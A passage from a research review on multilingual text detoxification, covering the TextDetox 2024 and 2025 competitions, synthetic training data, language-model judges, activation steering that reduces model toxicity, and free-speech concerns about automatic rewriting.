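SmurfCat fell from first place in the automatic ranking to second in the human one, while SomethingAwful rose from sixth to first. SmurfCat fine-tuned mT0, another multilingual model. For each sentence, the team generated several candidates and used the organisers' own toxicity and similarity models to select one. As in RUSSE-2022, selecting candidates this way favours a team in the automatic ranking. SomethingAwful used a Llama 3 model modified to refuse less often, with ten examples of detoxification in the prompt, and used a fine-tuned mT0 only for Amharic.

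Team cake prompted Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In English, the team scored lower than Delete in the automatic evaluation, but people rated its output almost twice as high as Delete's and slightly above the human references (0.907 against 0.885). With 100 sentences, the difference from the references is too small to be meaningful. The team also had the best Chinese result (0.838), but scored only 0.340 in Hindi.

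Some of the automatic scores make little sense. The human references had a J of only 0.20 in Chinese and 0.30 in Hindi, but human raters gave them 0.93 and 0.97.

Dementieva and colleagues noted that some systems scored higher than the human references in English, Spanish and German. In their results, some systems also did so in Russian and Arabic. This happened in German partly because raters gave the references only 0.72, the lowest score for the references in any language. No system matched the references in Chinese, Hindi, Ukrainian or Amharic.

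Backtranslation again did badly outside English, with human scores of 0.22 in Russian and 0.23 in Ukrainian. In six of the nine languages, raters preferred Delete to the organisers' own mT5 model, which was fine-tuned on the 400 pairs per language.

### TextDetox 2025

The second competition added Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Each new language came with 600 test sentences but no training pairs, so the competition tested how well systems could transfer detoxification to new languages. For the nine older languages, participants could train on the 400 development pairs from 2024. Dementieva again led the organisers' report, and Skoltech and AIRI remained partners. Ilseyar Alimova of Skoltech worked on the Tatar data, which AIRI paid for.

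*Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators created the new pairs. The organisers told them to delete words only as a last resort, but the methods otherwise varied by language. For Hebrew, annotators corrected drafts written by a language model. For French, initial tests with such drafts had shown biases, so an annotator wrote all the rewrites by hand. A Japanese doctoral student went through 3,488 sentences from an anonymous forum to find 600 suitable ones, and rejected most of the others because removing the toxicity would have left nothing.

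The organisers also changed all three parts of the joint score:

- **Toxicity:** An output gets zero if a classifier finds it more toxic than the source, and full marks if it is less toxic than the human reference. In between, its score depends on the classifier's probability.
- **Similarity:** The measure now compares the output with both the source and the reference. The weights were 0.4 and 0.6, as Dang and D'Elia report in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025).
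- **Fluency:** XCOMET, a model for evaluating machine translation, replaced ChrF. It takes the source, the output and the reference into account.

Suppose an output is less toxic than the reference, has a similarity of 0.9 to the source and 0.8 to the reference, and scores 0.9 for fluency. Its similarity score is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.84, so J = 1 × 0.84 × 0.9 ≈ 0.76.

Because of these changes, scores from the two years cannot be compared. The organisers reused the 2024 test sentences for the nine older languages, and on these the score for returning the toxic input unchanged rose from 0.126 to 0.475, while the score of the human references rose from 0.608 to 0.854. A score of 0.5 was among the best in 2024 but only slightly above that of the unchanged input in 2025.

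| System | Nine older languages | Six new languages | Tatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.854 | 0.847 | 0.825 |
| ducanhhbtt | 0.685 | 0.643 | 0.556 |
| jellyproll | 0.675 | 0.605 | 0.617 |
| Fine-tuned mT0 | 0.675 | 0.572 | 0.580 |
| GPT-4 | 0.637 | 0.579 | 0.468 |
| Delete | 0.536 | 0.510 | 0.573 |
| Backtranslation | 0.481 | 0.342 | 0.254 |
| Unchanged input | 0.475 | 0.482 | 0.510 |

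The mT0 baseline was SmurfCat's model from the previous year. On the older languages only four teams beat it, and none by more than about 0.01. It also outscored GPT-4, which was given instructions but not trained on the pairs.

GPT-4's and mT0's average scores on the six new languages differed by only 0.007, and each model led in three, though Dementieva and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 clearly outperformed mT0. mT0's training transferred unevenly. It scored 0.76 in French and 0.75 in Italian, perhaps because its training data included Spanish pairs, but in Hebrew and Hinglish it scored lower than the unchanged input.

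The best team on both groups of languages was ducanhhbtt, made up of Dang and D'Elia from the University of Copenhagen. They fine-tuned Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, partly on machine-translated pairs. In their prompts, they gave the model three similar examples and told it to find the toxic words, then work out the meaning, rewrite the sentence and check the result.

The pair also generated three candidates for each sentence and, according to their paper, kept the one with the highest joint score against the human reference. Participants had only the toxic sentences from the test set, not the references, so it is unclear how this worked in the final test. If the pair did have the references, their score would be too high.

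Dang and D'Elia read 150 outputs in each language and found that about 30% of the Amharic ones were ungrammatical or meaningless. In French and Italian, the model sometimes replaced a vulgar insult with a milder one, such as "idiots". Grouping the fifteen languages by how much language data was available accounted for two-thirds of the variation in scores.

### Tatar: word lists against large models

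Data is scarce for Tatar, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, and systems that used word lists did well in it. The best system for Tatar in 2025 was jellyproll, which combined mT0 with a list of replacements for toxic words. Delete, which used a list of 15,600 words, many translated from Russian, scored 0.573, higher than both GPT-4 and the overall winner but slightly lower than mT0.

This result somewhat overstates how good the word lists were. Unchanged toxic sentences also outscored GPT-4, at 0.510, so the formula strongly favors leaving the text alone. The joint score doesn't show whether GPT-4 wrote poor Tatar or merely changed too much.

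In the Skoltech-led study *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages*, Alimova, Monogov and colleagues (2026) set out to improve on these results. They said they chose Tatar because it had the lowest scores in the competition. This is true of the second ranking, in which a language model judged the outputs, but in the automatic ranking the best scores were lower in Amharic (0.491), Hinglish (0.511) and Hebrew (0.531) than in Tatar (0.617).

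Tatoxa works in four steps:

1. The researchers fine-tune a translation model on Russian and Tatar texts.
2. They use it to translate Russian detoxification pairs into Tatar and discard pairs whose meaning has drifted, which leaves 38,380.
3. They train three adapters for mT0 on these pairs.
4. Each adapter generates 60 rewrites of a sentence. The system picks the one of the 180 with the best combination of neutrality and similarity to the source.

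Tatoxa scored 0.695 on the 2025 Tatar test, which was still their benchmark in June 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.636, deleting listed words scored 0.579, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.562 and GPT-5 scored 0.539. The human references scored 0.825.

However, Tatoxa chooses among its 180 candidates with the same kind of toxicity classifier and the same similarity model that Alimova and colleagues then used to score it. The commercial models' outputs were not selected this way, and Alimova and colleagues report no human ratings. On a second test set of 701 new sentences, Tatoxa's lead over Claude shrank to 0.02 (0.680 against 0.660), which the selection alone could explain.

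In the second test set, annotators rephrased 607 of the 701 Tatar sentences and only deleted words in 60. Yet deleting listed words scored 0.585 on this set, higher than mT0.

The team also trained mT0 on a small set of pairs from one language at a time and tested it in Tatar. Tatar pairs gave a J of 0.560, French 0.557, Russian 0.490 and English 0.479. The team concluded that transfer is much worse than training on Tatar, but the French result contradicts this. Russian pairs helped much less than French ones, even though Tatar speakers borrow many Russian swear words. Russian pairs translated into Tatar were still the basis of Tatoxa. Translated training data had done poorly in the earlier studies. A better translation model may explain the improvement, but the selection step makes this hard to tell.

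Researchers elsewhere have worked on languages that the competitions did not cover. *Text Detoxification in isiXhosa and Yorùbá* (Agbeyangi, 2026), from South Africa, describes a system that runs on a laptop and was built with only 178 sentence pairs per language. A simple classifier flags toxic sentences, with an average accuracy of 63% in isiXhosa and 83% in Yorùbá. The system then looks up each flagged sentence in the corpus and returns the human rewrite, or replaces individual words if it finds no match.

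Agbeyangi reports that the system successfully rewrote every toxic sentence it detected. For sentences in the corpus, this only means that it found the stored rewrite. Some of those rewrites change the meaning. In one Yorùbá pair, "There is no hope for you" becomes "There is hope for you if you work hard", which the ParaDetox instructions would have ruled out.

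## 2024 to 2026: Large language models and content safety

People did most of the work of extending detoxification to new languages, so the group began using large language models to write training pairs and score other systems.

### Models as writers

Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025), in *SynthDetoxM*, built a corpus of 16,000 pairs, 4,000 each in German, Spanish, French and Russian. People had labelled the source texts as toxic, and language models wrote the neutral versions:

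1. The team split long texts into sentences and kept those in which Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service, found a toxic passage.
2. Nine open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, rewrote the sentences after seeing ten example pairs. For French, which had no human-written pairs yet, annotators wrote the ten examples.
3. A classifier removed refusals, since some models decline to work with abusive text. A second filter removed rewrites that had not cut the toxicity score by at least half.
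4. The team ranked the remaining rewrites by style accuracy multiplied by content similarity and kept the best. Copies and refusals rank low on this product.

Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 supplied the most accepted rewrites, although it occasionally put Chinese words into European sentences.

The team tested the corpus by fine-tuning the multilingual model mT0 on either human or synthetic pairs and calculating J with the 2024 competition formula. The comparison excludes French because it had no human pairs.

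| System | German | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| mT0, 400 human pairs per language | 0.446 | 0.344 | 0.472 |
| mT0, 400 synthetic pairs per language | 0.460 | 0.402 | 0.475 |
| mT0, all synthetic pairs | 0.482 | 0.470 | 0.546 |
| Qwen 2.5 with ten examples in the prompt | 0.402 | 0.443 | 0.428 |
| Human references | 0.733 | 0.709 | 0.732 |

With equal numbers of pairs, the synthetic data had a clear advantage only in Spanish. Most of the improvement in Russian came from having ten times as many pairs. The paper also contains a second set of scores, in which the model trained on human pairs does worse and the synthetic data have an advantage of 0.04 to 0.08 with equal numbers of pairs.

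These scores favour the synthetic pairs because the team selected those pairs using the same kinds of toxicity and similarity scores that make up J. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o preferred the output of the model trained on all the synthetic pairs in 59% of cases and that of the model trained on human pairs in 19%. This comparison used one language model to judge the effect of training data written by other language models, and people did not rate the outputs. Moskovskiy and colleagues report that in an earlier English-language experiment of their own, human raters preferred a model trained on synthetic pairs to one trained on human pairs.

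The filters can miss changes in meaning. In one of the paper's examples, a Russian sentence meaning roughly "I'm a man and you're shit" became "I'm a man, and you are wrong". This removes the insult but adds an accusation that the other person is mistaken.

Better prompts are an alternative to more training data. In *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024) first had GPT-4 describe 1,000 sentence pairs in each of the nine languages of the 2024 competition. For each sentence, GPT-4 labelled the toxicity level, tone, type of language and implied sentiment, and listed the offending words. Native speakers agreed with 98% of its answers, but noticed that it gave too much weight to certain keywords.

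The descriptions and rewrites differed between languages. German insults often played on words for refugees, while Hindi and Amharic speakers compared people to animals. In the rewrites, deletions made up 60% of the edits in Spanish but only 14% in Chinese, where annotators nearly always rephrased.

The team then grouped each language's sentences into three clusters based on how similar their descriptions were. In English, one cluster held vulgar and hostile sentences, which mostly need their swear words removed. Another held condescending or prejudiced sentences, which need more rephrasing, and the last held casual, playful ones, which need only small changes. For each new sentence, GPT-4 writes a description, the system finds the matching cluster, and GPT-4 rewrites the sentence using a prompt that includes that cluster's explanation and an example.

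This raised the average J to only 0.331, from 0.324 for GPT-4 with ordinary examples. Scores rose in seven languages but fell in Amharic and in English, where J went from 0.475 to 0.326. The team's statement that its method outperformed all baselines is true of the average, but deleting listed words scored higher in English, Chinese, Arabic and Amharic.

The Hebrew team in the 2025 competition adapted this kind of prompt to produce its drafts. According to Dementieva and colleagues, two annotators independently corrected 100 drafts and a third person settled their disagreements. The annotators' instructions listed faults to look for, such as softening a message too much, leaving out content or adding new information. For the other 500 sentences, one annotator wrote the rewrites and another checked them.

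The French annotator wrote the references by hand because model drafts had biases, which the organisers did not specify. This kept model phrasing out of the references, but Llama 3.1 70B had already filtered out sentences it classified as impossible to detoxify. It rejected about half of the most toxic Reddit sentences but only 22% of the milder ones, which removed many of the hardest cases from the test.

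### Models as judges

Automatic scores had disagreed with human ratings in both 2022 and 2024. For a second ranking in 2025, the organisers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, on 12,279 human-rated pairs of toxic sentences and rewrites from the two earlier competitions, and tested it on another 4,320. In most languages, its scores for content and toxicity matched human ratings better than those of larger models that were only given instructions.

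The models used as judges did not assess fluency reliably. Human raters had found 11,295 of the 12,279 training rewrites at least as fluent as the original, so a model could be right 92% of the time by approving every rewrite, and the fine-tuned models learned to do this. The untuned models' fluency scores correlated with human ratings at below 0.35 in every language, and the organisers considered none of these models suitable.

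The table compares this judge's joint scores with the automatic ones from the same competition.

| System | English (automatic) | English (LLM judge) | Nine older languages (automatic) | Nine older languages (LLM judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.822 | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.822 |
| MetaDetox | 0.742 | 0.893 | 0.685 | 0.812 |
| o3-mini | 0.688 | 0.893 | 0.562 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4 | 0.708 | 0.858 | 0.637 | 0.715 |
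| Fine-tuned mT0 | 0.727 | 0.843 | 0.675 | 0.768 |
| Delete | 0.473 | 0.453 | 0.536 | 0.558 |
| Unchanged input | 0.353 | 0.370 | 0.475 | 0.432 |

MetaDetox prompted a DeepSeek model to write several versions of each sentence and selected one based on similarity and toxicity. In English, the judge preferred the outputs of MetaDetox and the OpenAI models GPT-4 and o3-mini to the human references. The automatic formula ranked all three well below the references, probably because it rewards similarity to the references. Neither method ranked any system above the references on the nine-language average.

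Dementieva and colleagues concluded that some systems surpassed the human references in English, Spanish, Russian, Ukrainian and Hebrew. The Hebrew result is the least convincing. The judge gave the Hebrew references only 0.528, lower than eleven of the systems, whereas it gave the French references 0.888. Either the Hebrew references were poor or the judge was unreliable in a language that its training ratings did not include. Human ratings of the 2025 outputs could have settled this, but the organisers used only the two automated rankings.

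The judge also gave unchanged toxic sentences 0.432, probably because the rating scale gives a rewrite half marks for style if it is exactly as toxic as the original. The joint score was designed to give such copies zero, but it no longer does.

The choice of scoring method can even reverse conclusions about training data. A team named after Nikita Sushko, one of SynthDetoxM's lead authors, trained its 2025 system partly on that corpus. The system had lower automatic scores than the mT0 baseline in all four SynthDetoxM languages, with 0.657 against 0.754 in Russian. The LLM judge gave the same system the best Russian score in the competition, 0.835 against 0.809 for mT0.

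In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, Vitaly Protasov of AIRI, working with Dementieva, Panchenko and Nikolay Babakov, examined which scoring methods agree best with people. The study, which LREC published in May 2026, used 16,600 human-rated outputs from the 2024 competition in nine languages. The team calculated how strongly each method's scores correlated with the ratings:

- **Fluency:** ChrF, the character-matching measure used in 2024, had little or no correlation with human ratings in seven languages. XCOMET, the translation-evaluation model that replaced it in 2025, did better. Some prompted language models did better still in Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Ukrainian.
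- **Content:** ChrF did about as well as sentence embeddings. Comparing an output with both the source and the reference made little difference.
- **Toxicity:** Comparing the toxicity of the output with that of the source and the reference worked better than classifying the output alone, except in English. In every language but Chinese, at least one language model agreed with people better than this method did.

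The 2025 competition formula, which combines these newer measures, matched human ratings more closely than the 2024 formula in all nine languages. For the best overall results, Protasov's team recommended using a compressed version of XCOMET to measure fluency and content, and GPT-4.1 mini, with examples in its prompt, to measure toxicity. On the Russian ratings from 2022, however, this combination did worse than the team's classifier-based formula, so the best choice of judge depended on the dataset even within one language.

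An independent study by Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues in Prague and Galway, *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025), supports part of this advice. They compared dozens of measures with human ratings of English and Hindi detoxification, using outputs from other systems. The table gives rank correlations, which show how closely each measure's ordering of the outputs matches people's. Each cell lists English first, then Hindi.

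| Aspect | Traditional measure | GPT-4 | Llama-3.1-8B, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.36 / 0.37 (classifier) | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.18 / 0.16 |
| Content | 0.19 / 0.45 (embeddings) | 0.31 / 0.42 | 0.11 / 0.16 |
| Fluency | 0.00 / −0.13 (perplexity) | 0.13 / 0.17 | 0.13 / −0.02 |
| Overall | −0.18 / −0.19 (combined) | 0.62 / 0.59 | 0.14 / 0.23 |

Both studies found that a capable language model can judge toxicity better than a classifier and that fluency is the hardest aspect to score. Fluency is likely hard to score in part because modern systems rarely write bad sentences, which leaves little variation to measure. Llama-3.1-8B did poorly here without tuning, so tuning on human ratings probably explains much of the 2025 judge's success with the same model.

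The group's 2025 formula uses a human reference in all three of its parts, but Mukherjee and colleagues found that measures comparing an output with a reference generally did worse than measures comparing it with the source. Their results do not rule out XCOMET, which they did not test, but do give a reason to check whether writing 600 references per language improves the scoring.

### Where detoxification fits in model safety

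Most of the group's work is about posts that people write. The same models can also rewrite a chatbot's reply before a customer sees it, as in the group's 2021 example of the rude restaurant booking, but this does not make the chatbot less likely to produce rude text. Other researchers therefore try to change the language model itself so that it generates less toxic text, and they also call this detoxification.

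Pairs of toxic and neutral sentences are useful for changing a model because they differ mainly in tone. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *DESTEIN*, fed both sentences of each pair into a model and recorded the activations, the numbers that it computes internally, in each attention head. An attention head is a small component that gathers information from earlier words. They averaged the differences:

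z = average of [h(neutral sentence) − h(toxic sentence)]

where h is the head's output. While the model generates text, the method adds a fraction of z to that output. Suppose a head produces (5, 1) on average for toxic sentences and (2, 1) for neutral ones. Then z = (−3, 0), and adding 0.4 of it moves (5, 1) to (3.8, 1), closer to the neutral value. Researchers call this steering, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

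With GPT-2 Large, an older model, steering cut the probability of producing at least one toxic continuation across repeated attempts from 0.567 to 0.061. Perplexity rose from 27 to 38, so the text became somewhat less natural. GPT-2 wrote the toxic text in each pair and GPT-4 rewrote it, so the pairs did not come from ParaDetox.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, used ParaDetox as one of three sources of test data for a related method. Instead of steering every attention head, they looked for the few that cause toxic output. They scored each head by the estimated probability that toxicity would appear with a given feature of the head's output and disappear without it. They then steered only the highest-scoring heads, either in a fixed direction or in one calculated from similar examples. Their method reduced toxicity by up to 5.34% more than the methods they compared it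 with, though this best result may not come from ParaDetox. It also selected heads seven times faster.

Wang's team made the other two test sets by having a language model rewrite sentences from collections of hate speech, including implicit hate. These sets complement ParaDetox, which has few messages that are hostile but contain no rude words.

Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues say that a 2023 paper and a 2024 paper used ParaDetox as instruction data to make English models less toxic. Li and colleagues instead describe the 2023 method as steering a model with positive and negative prompts, so it is unclear how much that method relied on ParaDetox.

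Newer methods can work without sentence pairs. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into thousands of separate features. They found the features that respond to a list of profane and derogatory terms and subtracted them during generation. At high strengths, this reduced toxicity by up to 20% more than competing methods but made almost all of GPT-2 Small's text incoherent, while Google's larger Gemma 2 2B stayed fluent. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) describes a method that estimates how small changes to the input's numerical representation would affect the toxicity score, then changes the representation to lower that score. It does not need to learn a toxic direction in advance.

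ParaDetox has thus been a convenient but hardly essential test set for this research. Most of the evidence also comes from small models. Li's and Goyal's teams tested none with more than 13 billion parameters, and their results may not carry over to the much larger models behind today's leading chatbots.

### Polite but dangerous answers

A chatbot can explain how to make a poison without using a rude word. Its answer already meets the style condition for a successful rewrite, so ideal detoxification would leave it unchanged. A system must also keep the instructions to meet the content condition.

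A safe chatbot would refuse, but a refusal shares almost no content with the source and would get a joint score (J) near zero. The SynthDetoxM filters removed refusals as failed rewrites. Detoxification therefore cannot replace the safety training that teaches a model which requests to decline, and J does not measure whether a system is safe in this wider sense.

The group's Russian dataset of inappropriate messages is more relevant to this problem because its labels also cover harmful messages in polite words. A chatbot's operator could use a classifier trained on these labels to block harmful but polite replies, which a detoxifier would leave unchanged. The crowd workers' intuition may be reliable for judging a reply that recommends suicide, but most of them could not tell whether chemical instructions would work.

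### Free speech and misrepresentation

Automatic rewriting can also look like censorship. A platform that changes a post without asking makes its author appear to have said something else. Blocking a post also restricts speech, but it does not misrepresent the author. Even a good rewriting system can misrepresent people, because removing an insult often changes the message, as in the Russian rewrite that turned a call for a shooting into a call for punishment.

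The researchers reply that software should suggest a rewrite and let the user decide. Moskovskiy and colleagues write that they do not aim to suppress free speech or force changes on anyone. Dementieva and colleagues say that detoxification on communication platforms should ideally take the form of suggestions, and Protasov's team would leave the final choice to the user.

This answers the objection as long as users see the suggestion and can easily reject it. It also makes mistakes less harmful, since users can notice when a rewrite no longer says what they meant. But the researchers have released many of their models publicly and do not control how others use them. A platform could run the same software on every post without telling anyone. The objection is weaker for a company's own chatbot, because the company is responsible for both the original reply and the rewrite. The main risk there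 is to the customer, who may receive a polite rewrite that leaves out something important.
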